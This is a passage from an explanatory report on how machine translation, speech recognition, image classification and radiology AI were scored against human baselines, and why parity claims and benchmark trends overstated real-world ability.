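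A system could raise these shares by translating only the parts it was sure of. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, for short output. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, BP is e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise. *BLEUBERI*, a 2025 study of simple text-matching scores, gives the full formula (*BLEUBERI* (2025) uses it to train chatbots):

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ ln pₙ)

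Here pₙ is the share of matching sequences of n words, and each of the four weights wₙ is normally ¼. For the example this gives

BLEU = e^(1 − 11/9) × (5/9 × 3/8 × 2/7 × 1/6)^(1/4) = 0.801 × 0.316 = 0.253

or about 25 on the scale of 0 to 100 that most papers use. If another system writes "The talks broke down on Friday because neither side would attend", it gives the wrong reason but scores 89, because it copies ten of the reference's 11 words in order.

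Researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score, which reduces some of the effect of chance. Scores for single sentences show how crude the matching is. In *Polly Want a Cracker* (2019), a study of paraphrasing, the input was a question about what would happen if you hired two private detectives to spy on each other. A question about ordering two private eyes to follow each other scored between 0.20 and 0.25. So did a question about the Earth colliding with a black hole, which shares little more with the input than the opening "what would happen if".

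ROUGE, the usual overlap score for summaries, reverses the comparison. In its basic form, it measures the share of the reference's words, or word sequences, that appear in the machine's summary. If the sentences above were summaries, the good one would score 45% (5/11) and the wrong one 91%. Summaries are also harder to score by overlap because two good writers may choose different facts from the same article.

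The Dice coefficient, which compares outlines in medical images, depends heavily on the size of the object. If an expert draws a circle with a radius of ten pixels and a program draws it one pixel too small all round, Dice is about 0.90. With a radius of 100 pixels, the same one-pixel difference gives 0.99.

### What one person scores against another

A forecaster can look for the practical ceiling by scoring one person's work against another's. Papineni and colleagues did this in the 2002 paper that introduced BLEU, scoring a human translator on about 500 sentences of news. The translator scored 34.7 against four reference translations and 25.7 against two. Extra references raise the score because a word sequence counts as a match if it appears in any of them.

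Outlines of the same object vary less than translations of the same sentence, but experts still disagree on them. For the brain tumour benchmark BRATS, Menze and colleagues (2015) had up to four experts outline each tumour. Dice scores between experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.85, depending on the part of the tumour.

Extending a trend to a score of 100 therefore means predicting when a system will reproduce one person's exact wording or outline. If a translation system did this, the more likely explanation would be that the reference translation was in its training data, not that it had become a perfect translator.

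Scoring above the human value has no clear meaning either. Suppose two experts each mark 100 pixels as tumour and agree on 80 of them, giving a Dice score of 0.80. A program marks those 80, plus ten of the 20 that each expert marked alone. It scores 0.90 against each expert, although its marking is only a compromise between theirs and may be no more accurate about where the tumour ends. A translation system can similarly raise its score by always choosing the most common wording, while a skilled human translator with a distinctive style loses points.

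### When a better score means a worse translation

BLEU scores usually separate a very bad system from a good one, since a garbled translation shares little with any reference. This can make BLEU look more reliable than it is. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that the usual way of checking such scores against human ratings is highly sensitive to outliers and often leads researchers to trust a score too much.

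One poor system can greatly raise the correlation between BLEU scores and human ratings. Suppose people rate four good systems at 80, 81, 82 and 83, and their BLEU scores are 31, 33, 30 and 32. The correlation is zero, so BLEU doesn't help choose among them. If the researchers add a poor system with a rating of 50 and a BLEU score of 15, the correlation rises to 0.99. Mathur and colleagues recommend comparing systems in pairs instead, and counting how often the score improves when human raters find no real difference, or fails to improve when they do find one.

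In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft (2018) used the 2017 test from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual contest. They suspected that WMT's reference translation was poor, so they ordered two more. Translators wrote one from scratch and produced the other by editing the output of Google Translate. The table compares BLEU scores with people's average ratings on a scale of 0 to 100.

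| System | Human rating | BLEU, WMT's reference | BLEU, new translation from scratch | BLEU, all three references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 | 28.1 | 20.7 | 45.6 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 | 26.4 | 19.7 | 44.2 |
| Microsoft's public service | 56.0 | 24.4 | 17.1 | 41.2 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 59.4 |

Google Translate had the lowest human rating but the highest BLEU score against WMT's reference. It also led when all three references were used together, as expected, since one of them started as its own output. WMT's reference may have had a similar origin, because Hassan and colleagues had noticed that people hired to write references often start from an online translation. Against the reference translated from scratch, BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as the raters did, except that it swapped the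 last two, which the raters could not reliably tell apart.

A BLEU trend also reveals little about the distance to human level. Raters could not distinguish the research system from the new human translation, yet the system scored only 20.7 BLEU with that translation as the reference. Raters scored it nearly seven points above Sogou, but its BLEU lead on WMT's reference was only 1.7 points. In the GPT-3 extrapolation, Lukas Finnveden guessed a maximum BLEU score of 55 for other languages. The research system would have needed about 16 more gains of 1.7 points to reach that score.

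*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) traces part of the problem to how people write references. Translators tend to stay close to the wording and structure of the original, a style called translationese, so a system that translates more freely loses points. When linguists paraphrased the existing references, the scores agreed better with human judgements. Adding more ordinary references did not improve this agreement for high-quality systems.

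BLEU is still useful in some settings. *BLEUBERI* found that BLEU agreed with people's preferences among chatbot answers almost as well as leading models trained to predict those preferences, and that adding references improved the agreement. But those answers probably varied more in quality than the output of the best translation systems does.

Newer scores come from models that are trained to imitate human ratings and are better at recognising paraphrases. Developers can also train their systems to raise these scores. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Its developers had trained it using closely related scores. Human raters often ranked it much lower. For translation into Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 3.2 out of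 100, against 78.5 for a human translation. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that automatic scores can easily miss.

The AI company Cohere reported in *North Small Translate* (September 2026) that two widely used scores of this kind no longer tracked human ratings well. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge its own model instead.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

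Hassan and colleagues based their claim of parity on the ratings in the table, not on BLEU, which they called nearly useless for translations close to human quality. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Three people did each rating task. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to help catch careless raters, and adjusted the ratings for how strict or lenient each person was.

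"Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation" defines human parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. The research system averaged 69.0 and the new human translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings each, and the difference was not significant.

This criterion is easier to meet with a smaller study, because a test with too few ratings can miss a real difference. Hassan and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting about as many ratings per system as WMT did, in six rounds, three on the same sample of sentences and three on new samples. The human translation had the highest adjusted rating in five of the six rounds, though never by a significant margin over the best research system. This suggests a small human lead that no single round was large enough to confirm.

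The result also depended on which human translation was the baseline. The system scored level with one human translation but seven points above WMT's own reference, which averaged 62.1.

The researchers cautioned that parity did not mean the system was better than people or free of errors. In 500 sentences from the best system, they found wrong words in 7.6%, grammatical errors in 6.3% and missing words in 5.5%. The result applied to one test set and one set of human translations, and they did not claim that it would hold for other languages or kinds of text. The abstract was less careful and described the quality as "at human parity when compared to professional human translations".

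### What changed in the re-tests

Microsoft released its translations and ratings, and two groups used them to repeat the comparison under different conditions. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, recruited professional translators and showed them human and machine translations of news articles side by side. All the articles were originally written in Chinese. Four raters judged which version conveyed the meaning better, and four others, who did not see the Chinese, judged which was better English. Each rater saw some single sentences in random order and some whole articles.

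| Question | Unit | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 86 | 103 | No |
| Meaning | Article | 104 | 74 | Yes |
| Quality of English | Sentence | 106 | 66 | Yes |
| Quality of English | Article | 99 | 44 | Yes |

Even professional translators did not prefer the human version for its meaning when they judged single sentences, but 58% of those who had a preference chose it when they judged whole articles. An article about a phone app shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine gave it three different names, one of which began with "Twitter". Each name might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article would wonder whether they all referred to the same app.

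The preference for the human translators' English was significant even on single sentences. Microsoft had asked its raters to judge only accuracy of meaning, so its evaluation did not measure the quality of the English, where human translators were still clearly ahead.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined the test set. Only half of its 2,001 sentences were originally written in Chinese. WMT had taken the other half from English news and had people translate it into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating those sentences back into their original language. Translated text tends to be simpler. In this test, the vocabulary of the original Chinese half was 13% more varied than that of the translated half by one common measure.

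Two professional translators and three bilingual language researchers ranked a human translation against Microsoft's and Google's machine translations for each of 503 sentences, which they saw in their original order with the neighbouring sentences visible. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings similar to chess ratings. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. Microsoft's system scored higher on text originally written in English, by 1.06 to 0.77, but that difference was not significant.

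The choice of raters mattered too. On the original Chinese text, the professionals put the human translation ahead by 2.25 to 1.20. The other raters put it ahead by only 1.32 to 0.94, and that difference was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often. Toral and colleagues suggest that people without training in translation overlook subtle errors.

They then reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the crowd workers had rated the human translation about five points higher, a significant difference when those sentences were analysed alone. On the other sentences, the human translation had no lead. The original data therefore already contained evidence against parity, but combining the two groups of sentences had hidden it.

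Both re-tests were small, with five raters for Toral and colleagues and eight for Läubli and colleagues. Agreement between raters was low, and both groups tested only Chinese-to-English translation. The re-tests also did not show that the machine was far behind. Microsoft's system clearly beat Google Translate in the re-test, and on single sentences it was hard to distinguish from a human translator on meaning. Läubli and colleagues pointed out that the system translated each sentence on its own, and that systems able to use a whole document might narrow the gap.

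Toral and colleagues also criticised the human translations. In the half of the text originally written in English, they found errors such as "take a look of", and suspected that the translators were inexperienced or had edited machine output. Weak human translations make parity easier to reach, so better translators might have widened the gap further.

### Where machine translation stands now

Later systems narrowed the gap, and in many languages closed it. The 2025 WMT evaluation followed most of the advice from the re-tests. Its source texts originated in the source language, raters saw them as documents, and many of the raters were professional translators. For most language pairs, raters marked each error and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. The organisers also selected harder texts than before. The table shows some of the average scores from Kocmi and colleagues.

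| Translation | Human reference | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

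All these differences were statistically significant. Human references were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest system overall, matched or beat the human reference for ten of them. Any single forecast date for human-level translation would have been wrong for many of these languages.

In the last row, the best system beat the human translation into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, but the raters considered both almost worthless. Parity with a human translation therefore does not guarantee a good translation. However, these raters agreed with one another very little, so the low scores may partly reflect problems with the rating.

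Some of the other human references were probably weak too. Different agencies translated into different languages, and the organisers note that the work did not go through the checks that a published book or a sworn translation usually gets. The Russian reference, which lost by 13 points, also had the lowest average score when two AI models judged the references. By contrast, raters with three to 25 years of experience as translators preferred the Icelandic reference by ten points.

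A closer look at Serbian further supports the machine's lead. A researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 documents from nine sources, noting especially natural phrases as well as errors. Many of the official marks were unreliable, because raters had missed non-existent words and flagged correct passages. Gemini still came out clearly ahead of the human translator, although especially natural phrases made up slightly more of the human version (about 4% of its words, against 3.5% for Gemini).

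Error marking can also miss what makes a translation good. Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, which surprised the organisers. They suggest that raters may give high marks to a passage without errors even if it loses the author's voice. In October 2026, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* similarly reported that systems now surpass the human reference in accuracy, but stressed that preserving the meaning is only one part of good translation. WMT's ratings may also be reaching the limit of their ability to tell systems apart. They could not separate seven of eight systems, while a more detailed method sorted the eight into seven levels on the same sample.

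The 2026 contest again relied on human raters. The published ratings cover 48 systems and include 561,481 marked errors (*In the Blind*, 2026). But human translation is losing its place as a separate baseline. In its plans for the contest, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to produce references by editing machine output, and said that many language pairs would have no human reference. The score of an edited machine translation doesn't show what people can do unaided, and without a reference there is no human score to compare systems with. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of WMT's expert ratings, goes further and says in its title that human references "are no longer the best translation".

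In the call for its 2026 terminology contest, WMT (2026) says that general systems translate widely used languages almost as well as humans, but that scientific, technical and legal texts full of specialist terms leave much room for improvement. Systems handle such terms almost perfectly in single sentences but much less well across a whole document, the same weakness that Läubli and colleagues found in 2018.

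## Speech, images and X-rays: parity on the test, gaps in use

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers announced that computers had matched or beaten people at labelling photographs, transcribing telephone calls and spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The scores were real, but the systems did worse when the speakers, photographs or hospitals changed, and hospitals still cannot hire enough radiologists.

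### Word error rate

Speech researchers score a transcript by its word error rate (WER), which compares it with a careful human transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with others, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words in the human transcript. Suppose a patient says "please move my Tuesday appointment to half past four", and the system writes "please move Tuesday appointment to a half past five". It left out "my", added "a" and replaced "four" with "five", so the WER is 3/9, or 33%.

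Only the last mistake would make the patient miss the appointment, but all three count equally toward the word error rate. The rate can't fall below zero, but it can exceed 100% if a system adds enough words. The human transcript isn't a perfect answer key, because two careful listeners may disagree about a mumbled word.

### Two measurements of the same skill

Microsoft based its claim of parity on recorded telephone calls that the US standards agency NIST had used for testing in 2000. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic, while in the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

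Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4% for such calls. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) could trace that figure only to a "personal communication". To get a better estimate, they added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm without comment. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. The transcribers worked from the same short fragments that Microsoft's system received, with only one side of the conversation at a time.

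IBM doubted the result and ran its own measurement, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three transcribers, chosen for their past work, studied the transcription rules and listened to the audio three or four times. A fourth then checked their transcripts.

| Transcriber or system | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
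|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was about 21 words out of 21,400. IBM used transcriber 2 as the human baseline and concluded that nobody had reached parity yet.

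Microsoft's human baseline measured routine professional transcription, while IBM's was the best result from three transcribers who were trying hard. IBM picked the best transcriber after seeing the scores, which makes human performance look better, and its transcribers knew about the experiment, as *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out. On Switchboard, whether IBM's system outperforms humans depends on which transcriber is the baseline, since it beat one of the three and lost to the other two.

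On CallHome, all three of IBM's transcribers beat the company's system by at least 2.5 points. Saon and colleagues attributed most of the difference between the two CallHome baselines to words that Microsoft's transcribers had left out. They also explained that Switchboard was unusually easy for machines because 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training recordings, so the systems had already learned their voices. Nearly all the training conversations were between strangers, which made the family calls in CallHome unfamiliar.

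Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard in August 2017, so IBM's stricter baseline delayed parity on that test by only ten months. A forecaster who had treated Switchboard as representative of telephone speech in general would have been off by much more. IBM's system needed 7% fewer errors on Switchboard to match the company's best transcriber, but 34% fewer on CallHome.

### Accents, noise and overlapping speech

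Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's system did best, with error rates of 27% and 15%, but these were still several times Microsoft's error rate on Switchboard.

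Those systems are long out of date, but later ones also had trouble with accents. In 2023, Sanabria and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested newer systems on conversations between people with many English accents. The best had a WER of 19.7%, compared with 2.7% on Americans reading aloud. Part of the difference is because conversation is harder to transcribe than reading, whatever the accent.

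Noise and overlapping talk can raise error rates even more. The 2018 CHiME-5 contest used recordings of dinner parties in real homes, where guests interrupted one another and the microphones were across the room. The winning system had a WER of about 46%, two years after the announcement of parity.

Speech recognition systems have improved greatly, but their error rates still depend on the recording. By July 2025, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen had a word error rate of 1.6% on clear audiobook recordings and about 10%, roughly six times as high, on business meetings, even though each speaker wore a microphone. People also make more mistakes on difficult recordings, so a forecaster would need a human baseline for each condition to say which ones machines have mastered.

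### ImageNet's 5.1%

In ImageNet's yearly contest, systems had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories that included about 120 breeds of dog. A system could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label.

The human baseline came mainly from one person. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 photographs and labelled another 1,500 with a top-5 error of 5.1%. A second person practised on only 100, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%. The contest's organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, published both figures, but 5.1% became the human baseline on the charts.

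Many of Karpathy's 76 mistakes had little to do with eyesight. In 28 cases he confused similar categories, such as two breeds of dog, and in another 18 he had not realised that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, got 102 of the same photographs wrong, only 30 of which Karpathy also got wrong.

In February 2015, Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and Google reported 4.82%. Karpathy's error rate had a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so neither result established whether the systems were more accurate than he was. In December, Microsoft's ResNet reached 3.57%, clearly below Karpathy's error rate. Microsoft's researchers had cautioned in February that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general.

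### New photographs and new labels

Recht and colleagues (2019) tested whether these scores would hold on 10,000 new photographs, which they collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the first guess (top-1 accuracy) fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although the models' ranking hardly changed.

Scores fell mainly because small differences in how photographs were selected made the new test harder, not because models had memorised the old one. When people build such a test, online workers look at candidate photographs and say whether each one shows a given object. The drop disappeared when Recht and colleagues kept only the new photographs that workers had accepted most often. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later found that chance variation in the workers' votes had hidden some of the difference in selection. Correcting for it left only 3.6 points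 of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

The original labels were also a problem, because many ImageNet photographs show several objects but each has only one label. Beyer and colleagues (2020) had people list every category that applied. Judged against these lists, the original labels were right about 90% of the time, and the best models of 2020 scored slightly higher. Models could therefore make further gains on the original labels partly by learning the labellers' habits.

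Shankar and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with people more carefully. They trained five people on the categories and gave credit for any correct label. Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five people, so parity came about five years later than announced. The people did equally well on the old and new photographs, while every model did worse on the new ones. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people still led the best model by about four points on the old photographs and about ten on the new.

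In a 2022 paper, Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake made by some of the best models, which were right on about 97% of photographs when any correct label counted. Nearly half of these were acceptable answers, and about 40% of the real mistakes were obvious to a person. The models were therefore better than their scores suggested but still made some errors that few people would make.

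The strongest models now lead on some broader tests too, such as HumanVQA's questions about pictures.

### A forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these results, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic also quotes him as saying "It might be 10 years". The argument was that neural networks had become very good at classifying images, and radiologists classify images. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling.

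A year later, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) at Stanford seemed to confirm the first half of the forecast. In *CheXNet*, they trained a network of the same name on about 100,000 chest X-rays and compared it with four radiologists on another 420. They used the F1 score, the overlap measure from SQuAD, but counted X-rays marked as pneumonia instead of shared words.

| Reader | F1 score |
|---|---|
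| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 |
| Average of the four | 0.387 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 |

CheXNet beat the average radiologist but not the best one. Its lead over the average was barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.084).

The comparison also had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored CheXNet against each of the four radiologists, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet, so the scores measure agreement between readers. As with outlines of tumours, a reader whose judgements fall between everyone else's can score well without being right more often. The low scores also indicate how much the radiologists disagreed.

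The test was narrow in other ways, which the researchers acknowledged. All the readers saw only one image, taken from the front, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. None had the patient's history, which can distinguish pneumonia from conditions that look similar. These limits applied to both the people and the machine, so the result doesn't show which would have gained more from the missing information.

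### The same network at other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

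| Training X-rays | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two drops were not statistically significant, since the Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia. But the network trained at NIH dropped to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, the one trained at Mount Sinai dropped to 0.717 at NIH, and both drops were significant.

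The highest score, 0.931, is the most misleading. The network trained on both sources got that score on a mixture of X-rays from the two, but scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. It did better on the mixture because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH ones. About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other X-rays did. Someone who ranked the X-rays by hospital alone would have had an AUC of 0.861. The researchers trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

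Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by building training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, or ten times as common at one. The tenfold difference raised the network's score on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as on new ones from the training hospitals.

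Other radiology software has had similar trouble. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a recent review, found that all six models it covered did worse on independent data, though the sample was small and the drops were mostly slight. The largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy people a test correctly clears. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports drops of up to 20 percentage points. She adds that 38% of the radiology models that disclosed their number of test sites in 2024 had been tested at only one hospital.

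Even software that works on the local images may not help the doctors who use it. In the 1990s, early programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms improved doctors' accuracy in trials, and by 2010 US clinics were using them on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002, clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding any more cancer. One likely reason is that doctors relied on it too heavily. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who used the software found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group who read the same films without it found 68%.

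Human test scores can be just as poor a guide to performance in practice. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers that found almost no correlation between their accuracy on a standard set of films and their accuracy with real patients. A human baseline from such a test may therefore be a weak measure of how well people do the work it is supposed to represent.

### Radiology ten years on

Many hospitals use AI in radiology. The US market had 25 AI products for radiology in 2016, and regulators approved another 253 in one recent year, according to Issue Number One (2026), a City University of New York journalism site. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% the year before, but the Royal College of Radiologists' annual census found no overall reduction in workload. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reports that AI reduced work most when used to draft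 reports. Only 11% of departments used it for this, and 24% of those said it reduced their work.

Demand for radiologists has stayed high. The same census put the UK's shortage at 2,300 radiologists. In the United States, the number of practising radiologists rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, barely faster than the population grew, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Training places rose by 33% between 2010 and 2025. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, the third highest among medical specialties in a survey cited in AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*.

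In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together, which he said would make radiologists much more efficient.

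This defence has some merit. Knowable Magazine argues that Hinton was right about the technology, which now matches or exceeds radiologists on some tasks, but wrong about the job market. Most products still detect only one condition in one type of scan, though this may be changing. In September 2026 the journal Science published a general-purpose imaging model from Alibaba, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). The head of New York City's public hospitals thinks AI could already replace a great many radiologists, a view that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes and disputes.

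The original forecast may have been right about the direction of the technology, but its advice to stop training radiologists depended on the date it gave, and even the longer limit of ten years has now passed. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees after the 2016 intake, no new radiologists would have qualified from 2022 onwards. At more than 1,000 places a year, the country would now have at least 5,000 fewer radiologists, in a workforce of about 38,000 that is already too small.

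### Which gaps better models can close

Narrow test conditions are the easiest of these problems to correct. Developers can train a speech system on meetings and accented speech, and forecasters can plot a separate trend for each. The performance gap between audiobooks and business meetings should then shrink as models improve, though systems will reach human parity at different times on different kinds of recording.

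Raising a benchmark score does little to close the gap between results on the original test and results on new data. On ImageNet, each point a model gained on the original test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new photographs. At that rate, a ten-point gain would close only about one point of a 12-point gap. The pneumonia network was a worse case, because part of its score came from recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. Extending a trend in such scores would partly predict how well networks can exploit a flaw in the data. The remedy is to plot results from hospitals that supplied none of the training images.

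A higher test score can't close a gap that exists because the job includes work the test doesn't measure. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many cases. Hospitals would then need 36% fewer radiologists for the same number of scans, or the same number of radiologists if demand for scans rose by 56%.

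Such a rise is possible. After hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 98% more productive at reading CT scans, and none lost their jobs. The number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors ordered more once results came back faster. Demand might not rise as much a second time. The 36% figure is also probably too low for the many radiologists who now read scans from home.

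Hospitals also need someone to take responsibility for a diagnosis. US regulators set a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. Better evidence of accuracy might eventually change both policies, but forecasters can't predict when from a trend in F1 scores.

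## What a high score leaves out of real work

Current models score near the maximum on tests much broader than a set of chest X-rays, but a high score can still overstate how much work they can do. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the same model met only 65% of the requirements on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do.

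A high score can overstate how well a model would do real work, partly because a model that can solve a problem may not solve it every time. Automatic graders also accept work that a person would send back, and benchmarks leave out most of the tasks people do in their jobs.

### Right once or right every time

Two different systems can both have an accuracy of 90%. Suppose one always answers the same 90 questions out of 100 correctly and misses the other ten, while another has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on any try. If each system tries every question four times, the first gets 90 questions right all four times and the second only about 66. Taking the majority answer from three tries would raise the second system's accuracy to 97% but leave the first at 90%. To fix the first system's errors, someone would have to identify the ten questions it misses and have a person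 answer them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of reliability for 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but not the task.

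The researchers ran each question six times and estimated pass^k, the chance that a model gets it right on all of k tries:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of tries, c is the number of correct tries, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. A model that gets five of six tries right has an ordinary score of 83%. But only five of the 15 possible sets of four tries have no mistakes, so its pass^4 is 33%. Multiplying the pass^4 values of the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

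| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Whole family, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on whole families. Some of that drop occurs because a model has more chances to make a mistake in 16 answers than in one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, it would have passed only 70% of the families. It passed 92% because it failed the same few questions nearly every time. GPT-6 Luna's answers often changed from one try to the next. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed and half from inconsistent answers.

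A model's success on one question was also a poor guarantee of success on its variants. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the models failed that variant on 78 of 108 tries and the other three questions on 11 of 324. A company that tested a model on one version of a task could easily misjudge how well it would do on another.

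An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misread images, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A forecaster who extended a trend in text-only scores could therefore badly overestimate progress on tasks that involve images.

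These error rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday requests of similar difficulty, because Kelly and colleagues accepted a question only if at least one model from an earlier group had got it wrong. However, 16 of the 18 models in the table's full version came out after the team had finished writing the questions.

The study also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Four people answered each original question once, without a calculator, and were right 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. The best models were more accurate on a single try. The researchers didn't ask people to repeat a question or attempt its variants, but if people's mistakes were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People and models also struggled with different things. People were least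 accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest kinds of question for people and among the hardest for models.

### Code that passes its tests

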